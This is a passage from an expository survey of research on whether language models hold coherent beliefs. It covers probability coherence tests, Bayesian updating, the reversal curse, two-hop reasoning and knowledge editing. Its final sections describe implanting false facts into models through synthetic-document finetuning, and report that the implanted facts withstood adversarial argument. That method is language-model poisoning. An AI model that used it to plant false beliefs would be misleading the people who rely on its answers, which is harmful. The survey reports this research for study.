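Incoherent probabilities are also less accurate than they need to be. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) cites a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever happens. For example, if a model assigns 0.7 to A and 0.5 to not-A, changing these to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the total squared error from 0.34 to 0.32 if A happens and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't.

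Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. They asked separately for the probability of each event and of combinations such as "rainy and cold", then put the answers into expressions that should equal zero, including

Z₁ = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Z₃ = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

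The models' answers, like people's, gave a Z₁ close to zero and a Z₃ above zero. In general, the more an expression's plus terms outnumbered its minus terms, the further it was from zero.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory of human judgement in which people estimate a probability from a few imagined cases and combine the result with a prior centred on 0.5. If θ is the underlying probability, N the number of imagined cases and β the strength of the prior, the average judgement is

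(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. The weather probabilities become 0.58 for rain, 0.50 for cold, 0.42 for both and 0.66 for either, and the probability of cold without rain rises from 0.1 to 0.18. Z₁ is still zero, and P(rain) + P(no rain) is still 0.58 + 0.42 = 1, but Z₃ is 0.58 + 0.18 − 0.66 = 0.10. A model with this bias would satisfy both of the rules above but would lose 0.10 to a bookmaker who built a bet around Z₃. Passing one or two rules is therefore weak evidence of coherence.

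Zhu and Griffiths accept that a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the imagined cases, fits the models' answers as well, and a model that answered 0.5 to everything would also produce this pattern. The larger models' answers were closer to zero and varied less when the researchers repeated a question, but none of the models was fully coherent.

### Checking forecasts before the outcome is known

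Coherence tests are especially useful for forecasts, because nobody can mark a prediction about 2028 until 2028. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten such tests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They measured incoherence as the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. In their market, prices move as the trader buys, so the profit is smaller than in the ticket example. If p is the probability the model gives to A and q the probability it gives to not-A, the profit is

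−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 for an event and its opposite give a profit of about 0.043. A model counted as failing if the profit was 0.01 or more, which is about what probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, so probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01, whose sum is also 0.1 away from 1, give a profit of about 0.057.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the negation test on 58% of prediction-market questions and the and/or rule on 65%. It also failed on 56% when the second question only reworded the first. Many of its negation failures may therefore come from giving inconsistent probabilities for the same event, rather than from difficulty with "not".

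Models with more coherent forecasts were usually more accurate, but the strength of the link depended on the rule. The rule that best predicted accuracy was P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B). Across models, violations of this rule correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on the prediction-market questions and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The link is partly due to better models tending to be both more coherent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also note that a forecaster that always answered 50% would be useless but would still pass several of the tests, including negation.

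### Changing a probability when evidence arrives

Researchers can also check whether a model's own numbers follow Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.2 probability of having a disease. It also says that a certain symptom occurs in 90% of people with the disease and 30% of people without it. After learning that the patient has the symptom, it should put the probability of disease at

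(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

If it says 0.75 instead, its numbers don't fit together, whatever the medical facts are.

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues run this test with odds. The symptom is three times as common among people with the disease, so the odds should rise from 1:4 to 3:4. The researchers obtain the probabilities in separate conversations, then compute the correlation, on a logarithmic scale, between the changes Bayes' rule predicts and the changes the model makes. The correlation rises as models get larger, but a high correlation doesn't show that the changes are the right size. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the same measure round by round in games, both to the beliefs a model states and to estimates taken from its internal activity.

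*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account and measured how far each departs from Bayes' rule. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often did better than exact Bayesian calculation on tasks that used the resulting probabilities.

The disease example shows how this can happen. If the symptom actually occurs in only 10% of people without the disease, the right answer is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. The model's incoherent answer of 0.75 is much closer to this than the 0.43 that follows from its own figures, because one of those figures was wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is faulty. Such a model can give good judgements that its stated reasons don't support.

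Matching Bayes' rule shows little when a model's answers are extreme. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that after seeing evidence, GPT-4o and Claude gave probabilities similar to those calculated from their own earlier answers, as people do. But the models' answers were often extreme. In one of the studies, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite, meaning it gave the evidence zero probability under one of the two hypotheses. Bayes' rule then requires certainty in the other hypothesis whatever the starting probability, so a model could match the rule without weighing the evidence against that probability.

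A model also shouldn't be able to predict which way its own probability will move. If it gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 now and expects its next sample of evidence to move this to 0.9 or 0.5 with equal chance, its probability should already be 0.7, the average of the two. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models violated it in controlled experiments, and examines how a model's probabilities drift as it reads its own previous outputs, which contain no new evidence about the world.

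### More capable models

The newest results are better, at least within one conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether models' probabilities add up to 1, whether models rate a broader event at least as likely as a narrower one, and whether they give two descriptions of the same event the same probability. Models often broke these rules when the questions were asked in separate conversations, but the stronger ones mostly followed them when all the questions were in one conversation.

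A model that can see it has just given A a probability of 0.7 only has to subtract to get 0.3 for not-A. When the two questions are asked in separate conversations, the probabilities can reliably add up to 1 only if the model arrives at them in a stable way each time. Coherence within a conversation therefore shows that a model can apply the rules of probability, but it is weaker evidence of a settled credence in the weights than coherence across conversations.

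Reasoning before answering also brought updates closer to Bayes' rule in all three models the researchers tested this way. The models reconstructed the rule correctly, and their remaining errors were in arithmetic. With reasoning, Google's Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent over up to ten rounds of evidence.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) gives a less favourable picture of the leading models. It tests whether their answers follow the law of total probability, which says that an event's probability equals the average of its probabilities in each possible situation, weighted by how likely each situation is. For example, if the probability of rain is 0.3, and a train is late with probability 0.5 in rain and 0.1 otherwise, the overall probability of a late train is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. The model has to infer the possible situations from the context.

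Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular questions, tended to accompany wrong answers and was unrelated to how long a model reasoned. This may be compatible with the benefit of reasoning in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, because reasoning can correct a calculation, but more of it may not help a model that has misjudged the situation.

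The evidence on logic is older. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tested Claude and Mistral models on the same dataset as Hase and colleagues. It counted a case only if the model accepted both the premise and the rule linking it to the conclusion. Larger models were somewhat more coherent, with the exception of Claude 1.2, which was the most coherent.

### Adding a solver

Researchers can use a separate program to remove contradictions from a model's answers without improving the model itself. BeliefBank stores Macaw's answers and its confidence in each, and a solver then looks for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty. The penalty is the sum of Macaw's confidence in each changed answer and the weight of each broken rule.

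Macaw accepted both that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate. Suppose, with invented figures, that its confidence was 0.9 that a pine is a plant, 0.9 that it is a tree and 0.6 that it is a vertebrate. The rule that nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate has a weight of 1.0, and the rule that trees are plants has a weight of 0.8. Keeping all three answers breaks the first rule, for a penalty of 1.0. Rejecting "plant" brings a penalty of 1.7, made up of 0.9 for changing the answer and 0.8 for breaking the rule about trees. Rejecting "vertebrate" brings the smallest penalty, 0.6, so the solver rejects it.

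The solver raised consistency from about 72% to 96%, and the F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy, from 69 to 86. Kassner and colleagues also tried reminding Macaw of its earlier answers. Macaw wrongly said that swallows have gills, but answered correctly after a reminder that a swallow is not a fish. The solver also made mistakes, such as overturning Macaw's correct answer that a rat is not a cat. Weak rules about having tails and catching mice together outweighed a strong one.

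People chose and checked BeliefBank's rules, whereas a later system, REFLEX, gets them from the model. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes how REFLEX asks a model why each possible answer might be true, then whether it accepts each reason and whether the reasons support the answer. It repeats this for the reasons themselves, building a network of more than 350 statements per question on average, and passes the network to a solver. In one case, the model accepted that heating ice will melt it, that melting ice will leave a puddle, and that together these entail that heating ice will leave a puddle. But it rejected the conclusion, and the solver reversed that answer.

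REFLEX raised consistency on three sets of science questions from 86–88% to about 96%, but accuracy hardly changed, rising from 79.4% to 79.9% on one set. BeliefBank's accuracy probably rose much more because its rules brought in correct information from outside, while REFLEX could only rearrange what the model had produced. Paleka and colleagues saw something similar when they adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit. The forecasts became more coherent on the rules used in the adjustment, but they didn't reliably become more coherent on other rules or more accurate.

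In both systems, the model's weights stay fixed and the solver changes only the stored answers, so Kassner and colleagues attribute the improved beliefs to the overall system. This is reasonable for someone who only uses the complete system, but anyone who asks the model directly will get the same contradictions as before.

REFLEX's corrections are evidence about the model, because the reasons behind them come from the model itself. In the ice example, the model had everything it needed to reach the right conclusion but didn't use it. The repair is also limited to one question at a time, since REFLEX doesn't keep its network for the next one. Kassner and colleagues suggest passing the corrections back into the model by finetuning it or editing its weights. That would make the model itself more coherent if the corrections carried over to questions the solver had never processed.

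## Does a model work out what follows from the facts it has learned?

Coherence tests compare answers a model can already give, so they don't always show whether it derived one answer from another or learned both separately. A more direct test is to teach a model a new fact and ask about something that follows from it. If researchers invent the fact, they know the model can't have read the conclusion anywhere. Most of this work has tested two simple kinds of conclusion: the same fact stated in reverse, and what follows from combining two facts.

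### Facts that work in one direction

If Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, then the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 and an early Llama model on invented facts like this one and found that models that learned a fact in one order didn't learn it in the other. They wrote 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 different wordings. They also included a third set of facts in both orders, so the models could learn that such statements can be reversed.

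After training on sentences that put the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when a new question also put the description first. When the question gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. After training on sentences that put the name first, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time when asked about the name, but never gave the right name when asked about the description.

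A model that had partly drawn the inference might give the right name a higher probability than other names. Berglund and colleagues found no detectable difference between the probability of the right name and that of a name chosen at random from the same dataset. Larger models, more documents and other training settings didn't help.

The effect also seems to reach facts about real people. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it could name a parent 79% of the time, producing 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked for the child in each pair, GPT-4 succeeded for only 33%, even though they counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

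This evidence is weaker, because the researchers didn't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text, and a famous name is probably a better cue than an obscure one. Training to protect people's privacy may also have made GPT-4 give fewer answers, though Llama models without such training showed the same gap.

The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. GPT-4, for example, had no trouble inferring "B is A" from "A is B". People also find some things harder to recall backwards, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human failure as complete as the models'.

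The way training works roughly explains this. When a model reads "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*", training adjusts the weights to make the title more probable after the name, but not the name more probable after the title. Recall starts from what the model has stored about the subject of the question, so the model has something to retrieve when asked about Hawthorne but nothing when asked about the piece.

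### Missing logic or a fixed order?

A model could fail to reverse "A is the father of B" because it doesn't know that "father" and "son" are inverse relations, or because it knows this but still can't get from B back to A. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by training small models from scratch on text about invented people. The text stated each relationship in both directions for most of these people, but in only one direction for the people in the test.

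Suppose the text says that A is the father of B. The question "Who is the son of A?" requires an inference, since the text never calls B a son (in this artificial world, "father" always pairs with "son"), but it goes from A to B, as the sentence did. The question "Who is the father of B?" requires no inference, but it goes from B to A. In their best runs, the models answered more than 95% of the inferred questions correctly, but only about half of the backward questions, even though they had read the relationships those questions asked about.

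Models answered backward questions about friends about as badly as those about fathers, even though "friend" is the same in both directions and leaves no inverse to learn. When the training text stated people's jobs in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef"), the gap between forward and backward questions almost disappeared. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these reversal failures come mainly from the left-to-right order of training rather than from a failure to grasp the relation.

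Models also have to learn the relation itself through training. The researchers tested this with prompts about people who were not in the training text, such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of". Accuracy was near zero when the training text covered 2,000 groups of people, and rose above 95% once it included enough additional groups. A pretrained GPT-2 showed a similar jump, from 38% after 30,000 groups to 99% after 50,000. Training on more versions of each text also helped. With 10,000 groups, models trained on one version correctly completed 13.5% of the prompts about inverse relations, compared with 95.0% for models trained on ten.

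Zhu and colleagues used small models and formulaic sentences, and they didn't test backward questions on the pretrained GPT-2. Their experiment shows that a model can learn the logic and still fail because of the order, but it can't show that order explains every reversal failure in a large model.

### What the proposed fixes teach

The most obvious fix is to train the model on facts in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained on each text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but chosen pieces, such as names, left intact. Their models did much better on reversal tasks than models trained the ordinary way with the same amount of computation. They argue that collecting more text isn't enough, because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may appear in only one order across the whole internet.

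Other researchers changed what the model has to predict during training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. A finetuning method that lets Llama use text on both sides of a word raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined what such training changes inside a model. It compared ordinary next-word training with two kinds of masked training, in which the model has to recover hidden words. One was the method used for BERT. The other gave a left-to-right model a sentence with a word hidden, followed by the complete sentence to predict.

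Their simplest test used 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with a reverse. Models trained from scratch read 39,800 of the 40,000 possible sentences and then had to supply the 200 missing reversals. The other tests used finetuned versions of BERT-Large and Google's Gemma 3 4B. Ordinary training left accuracy near 0% on all of them. The table shows the results of masked training, including a version in which the model never had to recover the source, the entity that comes first in the original fact.

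| Test | BERT-style masking | Masking for a left-to-right model | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest test | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column explains much of the success. Hiding "Daphne Barrington" in a sentence about the film she directed makes the model predict the name from the film, which is nearly the same task as in the reversed question. If the name is never hidden, the model doesn't practice this, and its accuracy falls to zero. The other two columns don't isolate the effect of the method, because outside the simplest test they also involve different models.

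Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the network's internal state when it answers a forward question with its state when it answers the reverse. The two states stayed far apart, which suggests that the model stores the two directions of a fact as separate entries. The model could still have a standard way of converting one into the other. If so, the difference between the two states should be similar across facts, and a probe should be able to recognise it.

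In the left-to-right model, the probe couldn't distinguish this difference from the difference between two unrelated facts. In the BERT-style model, it didn't reliably separate the reverse from other facts about the same entity. The probe could detect only linear patterns, so a nonlinear connection is still possible.

A separate theory helps explain why such an entry works at all. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, studied models that write by filling in hidden words in any order. Learning to complete "___ is B" isn't quite the same as learning to complete "B is ___", because the gap has moved. In their simplified one-layer model, the support that B gives to the answer A is

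α × Y

where Y is how strongly the weights connect B to A, and α is how much attention the gap pays to B. Only α depends on where the words are. Training on the first sentence raises Y, and the second can then draw on the same Y. This fits the finding of separate entries, because the link from A to B has its own value. A masked model can use its B-to-A entry in more than one position, but it still has to learn that entry.

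Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a fix that doesn't easily fit this picture. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, but no reversed facts. A pretrained model with a billion weights then answered up to 50% of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before.

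Their explanation relies on a known tendency of training to settle on the smallest weights, by a particular measure, that still fit the data. A simplified version of their proof needs only four numbers, one for each link between an input name and an output name. "Alice's husband is Bob" sets the link from Alice to Bob to 1. Let x be the link from Bob to Alice, which no sentence teaches. The measure of size for such a two-by-two table is

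√(sum of the squares + 2 × |determinant|)

With only the husband sentence, the links from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob are 0, and the table's size is √(1 + x² + 2|x|), which equals 1 + |x|. This is smallest when x = 0, so the model learns nothing about who Bob's wife is. The identity sentences set those two links to 1, and the size becomes √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|). This is about 2.24 when x = 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 when x = 1, so the smallest table now includes the reverse link.

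The proof covers only a one-layer transformer and assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposites. Still, the experiment shows that a left-to-right model can sometimes answer a reversed question without having been trained in that direction. The reversal curse is therefore a strong tendency of ordinary training rather than a strict limit on left-to-right models.

### The same fact in the prompt and in the weights

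Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, either finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt, then asked the same questions. On questions about the fictional celebrities from the original reversal experiment, accuracy was close to perfect with the documents in the prompt and close to zero after finetuning.

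After finetuning, the model scored near zero, worse than guessing among the four names the test offered. It always preferred names that had been answers in its training, whatever the question. The low score therefore reflects this learned preference as well as a failure to make the inference. Even without the preference, a model that failed to make the inference would have done no better than guessing.

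The prompt probably helps because a transformer can attend to the text in it. If a question mentions *Abyssal Melodies*, the model can find the same title earlier in the prompt, with the composer's name beside it. After finetuning, the model has only slightly changed weights and no sentence to refer back to.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested syllogisms about nonsense creatures. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" imply that all troff are yomp. Finetuned models did better than chance, but they may not have needed logic. A model that has read "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" could write "All X include Z" by association alone. Association doesn't work for most kinds of syllogism. Models given the statements in the prompt did much better than the finetuned models.

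The gap was smaller when the facts were related to each other. Another test described 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words replacing the real ones. For example, gruds (dogs) were a type of abmes (mammals). On this test, finetuning alone produced some correct reversals. A model that has learned both that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings has another way to connect "eagle" to "bird", even if it does so by association rather than logic. Putting the documents in the prompt hardly helped with the hardest questions, in which the model had been given only a category's parent and had to infer the rest.

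All these results come from one model, now two generations old, and the researchers left newer reasoning models to future work. They also found that nonsense words can make the model less accurate at reading from the prompt, so the advantage of putting information in the prompt may be larger for ordinary facts.

### Chaining two facts

To answer "What is the capital of the country that contains the Great Barrier Reef?", a model needs to know that the country is Australia, which the question doesn't mention. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Australia the bridge entity. If the model has to answer at once, without writing anything first, it must retrieve "Australia" inside the network and use it to retrieve "Canberra", a process called latent reasoning.

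Models often fail two-hop questions even when they can answer both parts separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Press and colleagues with naming this the compositionality gap. In an invented example, if a model knows both facts for 800 two-hop questions but answers only 480 of them correctly, the gap is 320/800, or 40%. Counting only the questions for which the model knows both facts separates failures to combine facts from failures to remember them.

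A model can also answer correctly without latent reasoning. Its training text might mention the reef and Canberra together in reports about environmental policy, or it might guess Canberra because the question sounds Australian. Researchers can make such shortcuts less likely by discarding questions whose subject and answer appear together in training text, and questions the model still answers correctly when part of the wording is missing. They can rule out shortcuts more firmly by finetuning the model on invented facts.

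*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) finetuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, a model trained on the invented fact that Marta's favourite country is Australia might correctly name the capital of Marta's favourite country, because it already knew Australia's capital well. If the fact about the capital were also invented, the model would fail. The successes are good evidence of latent reasoning, because no text linking Marta to Canberra could have existed.

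A transformer's structure may explain why a model can fail to combine two facts it has learned. The network passes through its layers once for each token it writes, so it has to find the bridge, the item that links the two facts, early enough for later layers to use it. The second fact also has to be available in those later layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites evidence that models often retrieve the bridge correctly but then don't use it in higher layers. Tests in 2024 likewise found substantial evidence for the first hop but only moderate evidence for the second, and larger models improved only on the first.

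In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a successful chain of inference inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the banana experiment. The prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The researchers found activity representing Texas between the input "Dallas" and the output "Austin". When they replaced it with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the answer depended partly on the intermediate step, though the trace also showed a more direct link from Dallas to Austin. The model seems to have used a shortcut and an inference at the same time.

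Longer chains are harder to explain by a simple sequence of layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tested whether models work through questions of two, three and four hops in layer order, finishing one hop before starting the next. It also examined cases in which a model knew every individual fact but still got the whole chain wrong.

Chaining is also harder to learn than reversal when the facts are in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues tested whether their small models could conclude that A is C's grandfather if A is B's father and B is C's father. The models scored almost 0% after training on 50,000 groups of people and 47.6% after 100,000, compared with about 95% for inverse relations.

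### What writing out the steps changes

Writing an intermediate step turns a two-hop question into two one-hop questions. Once a model has written "The Great Barrier Reef is in Australia", it can retrieve the capital as it would for a direct question about Australia. Each new token also gets its own pass through all the layers, so the second retrieval doesn't have to fit into the layers left after the first.

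The finetuned models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* answered two-hop questions about their newly learned facts with high accuracy when they wrote out their reasoning, even for facts they couldn't combine silently. They had stored the facts, and they could draw the conclusion once they had written down the first one.

Writing probably helps less with reversal. A model that can't directly name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* can list composers and recall what each one wrote, much as someone might go through their friends to remember who has a birthday in May. This works only if the model lists the right composer.

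Models that write out their reasoning can now solve very hard problems. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research institute Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems. The best model scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and scores have risen steeply since. Solving such problems requires inference, so the reversal curse and failures on two-hop questions can't come from a general inability to infer. But models earn these scores with long written reasoning, so the scores don't measure what a model can infer without writing it out, or how much it infers while it is learning.

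### When the model draws the conclusion

Lampinen and colleagues added a model's own inferences to its finetuning data. They gave the model its training documents in a prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and finetuned it on this text along with the documents. Accuracy on the reversed celebrity questions rose from near zero to about the level the model reached with the documents in its prompt. On the larger set of categories, the model often did better after this finetuning than it had with the documents in its prompt.

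The original documents already implied everything in the extra text. The model could draw these conclusions when it read the documents in a prompt, but it mostly didn't draw them after ordinary finetuning on the same documents. Once the conclusions were written down, it could learn them like any other fact.

Mehri and Schütze taught models made-up emblems based on continents. They call a fact inert if a model can recall it but can't build on it in a given task. When their models gave a place the wrong emblem, it was the emblem for another continent, and that continent was more often among a probe's best guesses for the place than among the model's own answers. A model might say that Munich is in Europe but give it the emblem for Asia. The task called for generalisation rather than strict deduction, but it also shows that a model can state a fact without using it.

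Researchers can't observe directly whether a model drew a conclusion when it learned a fact. Berglund and colleagues point out that models learn to predict what people would write, so a model could have inferred something and still not write it. But the reversed answer became no more probable than a random one, which makes it unlikely that their models did this. Zhu and colleagues' models did reach unstated conclusions without help, but they had already read thousands of examples of the same relations in both directions, and they may have drawn the conclusions only when asked.

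These results suggest that language models often draw conclusions when someone asks a question, not when they learn the facts. People do this too. Someone can know for years that the reef is in Australia and that Canberra is the capital without connecting the two. But a person who has learned who composed a piece can normally name its composer from memory, while a model may need to see the original sentence again. So if a model fails to state a consequence, that is weak evidence that it lacks the underlying fact. If it works out a consequence from facts in a prompt, that is also weak evidence that it could do the same with facts it has stored.

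## When one learned fact is changed, does the rest change with it?

Suppose a researcher alters a model so that it names Perth as Australia's capital. If the model stored the capital as an isolated entry, it will still answer "Canberra" when asked where to watch Parliament. If the capital was part of a connected view of Australia, the model should now place Parliament and the embassies in Perth too. Its answers about unrelated matters, such as the population of Sydney, should stay the same.

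A model with accurate answers passes ordinary coherence tests even if it retrieves each answer separately. Changing one fact breaks the agreement between its answers, so the researcher can see whether the other answers change to restore it.

### Editing the weights

Knowledge editing means changing a fact that a model has learned. Early methods changed the weights where a fact seemed to be stored, and researchers judged them mainly by whether the model gave the new answer, even to reworded questions. Cohen, Biran and colleagues argued for a harder test in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). Changing one fact implies changes to related facts, which they called ripple effects, and they built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for them. Prominent editing methods often failed to make these changes. The benchmark was fairly easy, since it tested one edit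 at a time and no ripple more than two hops away.

Edits can also change things they shouldn't. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes such side effects mainly to correlations in the model's internal representations. On this account, an edit spreads to whatever the model represents in a similar way, whether or not it follows from the new fact. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites a method that uses chains of logical rules to extend an edit to related facts.

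### What a correct revision would be

Hase and colleagues argued in 2024 that model editing has no agreed standard of correct revision. In the Perth example, Section 125 of the Constitution requires the seat of government to be in New South Wales, but Perth is in Western Australia. Someone who came to believe that Perth is the capital might conclude that voters had amended the Constitution or that Parliament had ignored it. They would have to give up some earlier belief, but logic doesn't determine which one, so a benchmark that accepts only one of these answers would mark a coherent model wrong for giving the other.

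Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, raise the same problem with a false law of gravity. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance between two bodies, and they wanted a model to believe that it weakens with the cube. Would a year on Earth then have a different length? For a planet on a circular orbit of radius r around a star of mass M, the time it takes to go round is

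T = 2πr^(3/2) / √(GM) under the true law, and T = 2πr² / √(GM) under the false one

Under the false inverse-cube law of gravity, Earth's year would be about 387,000 times longer if the constant G kept its usual value in metres, kilograms and seconds. Someone could instead choose a new value of G that keeps Earth's year at 365 days, but then a year on Mars would last about 2.3 Earth years instead of 1.9. The statement "gravity follows an inverse-cube law" doesn't specify whether to change G or the length of Earth's year.

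Slocum and colleagues dealt with this by writing, for each false fact, a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true, with background, supporting reasons and some of its consequences. This makes it clearer which answers fit the new fact, but a model trained on the description is also trained on some of the fact's consequences.

### Implanting false facts

Slocum and colleagues wanted to measure belief depth, meaning how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary pretraining. They implanted 24 false facts with four levels of plausibility, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

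| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | 5 | Trump dropped his April 2025 tariffs within days and never imposed them |
| Recent event, before the data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and seals its own cracks |
| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

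The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact. For one of them, prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation), and the researchers kept the one that convinced the model best.

Another was AlphaEdit, a recent weight-editing method. It finds a layer that holds the fact and changes the weights there to link the subject to a new object, in a way meant to leave other facts unchanged. AlphaEdit needs short statements with a clear subject and object, so the researchers had to break each description into single-sentence claims.

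Their main method was synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on texts, written by another language model, that treat the false fact as true. For each fact they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, averaging about 500 tokens. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web texts and began each synthetic document with a marker that the model was not trained to predict. Without these precautions, the finetuned model tended to bring up the fact where it didn't belong. For example, a model trained on documents about a drug for the nerve disease ALS might mention the drug when giving advice on careers in healthcare policy.

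### Using the fact

Slocum and colleagues first checked whether the model used the fact when the prompt didn't mention it. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The last task is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from several guessed quantities, and the answer depends on how long ovens last at a given temperature. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

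Both prompting and synthetic documents led the model to use the false facts in all three kinds of question, although less reliably for egregious ones in the practical tasks. Some effects extended to distantly related questions. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

The edited models did poorly. Editing often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest, as Cohen and colleagues had found with earlier methods. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which is meant for changes like replacing Paris with Rome as the capital of France, not for a whole story about a vote in Kansas. But giving it many more rewritten versions of each claim brought no consistent improvement.

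### Defending the fact

Kansas voters rejected the amendment in 2022. The researchers told the prompted model and the finetuned model that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense, then asked how the vote had gone. The prompted model replied that voters had defeated the amendment, but the finetuned model still replied that it had passed, by 52% to 48%.

The finetuned model also kept defending the claim when Claude Sonnet 4 argued against it for four turns. Claude objected that such a narrow win could hardly have had such immediate legal effects, and the model attributed the result to high turnout in rural counties, a detail from its training documents. Prompted models often gave up the claim. Finetuned models generally kept all but the least plausible facts under this kind of pressure.

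Letting a model reason for longer barely helped it find implanted errors. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens about whether its knowledge was reliable. It noted that 350°F is common advice for baking cakes but still settled on the implanted figure of 450°F. It switched sides while reasoning no more than 10% of the time. They suggest that training in reasoning gives models little practice in questioning what they have learned.

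Authoritative evidence did have a strong effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, the finetuned models often gave up the false ones. But the original model, which had never been finetuned on the false facts, shifted towards them by a similar amount when the search returned the false account. These results are therefore better evidence of how readily models follow text in their context than of how firmly the finetuned models held the implanted facts.

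The clearest failure concerned gravity. The finetuned model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated it. The model had no reason to calculate with a law it rejected, as a person might in an exam or for the sake of argument. It seems to have kept the true law in its weights and retrieved one law or the other depending on the type of question. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly uses separate mechanisms to name a banana's colour and to check statements about it.

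### Resemblance to true facts

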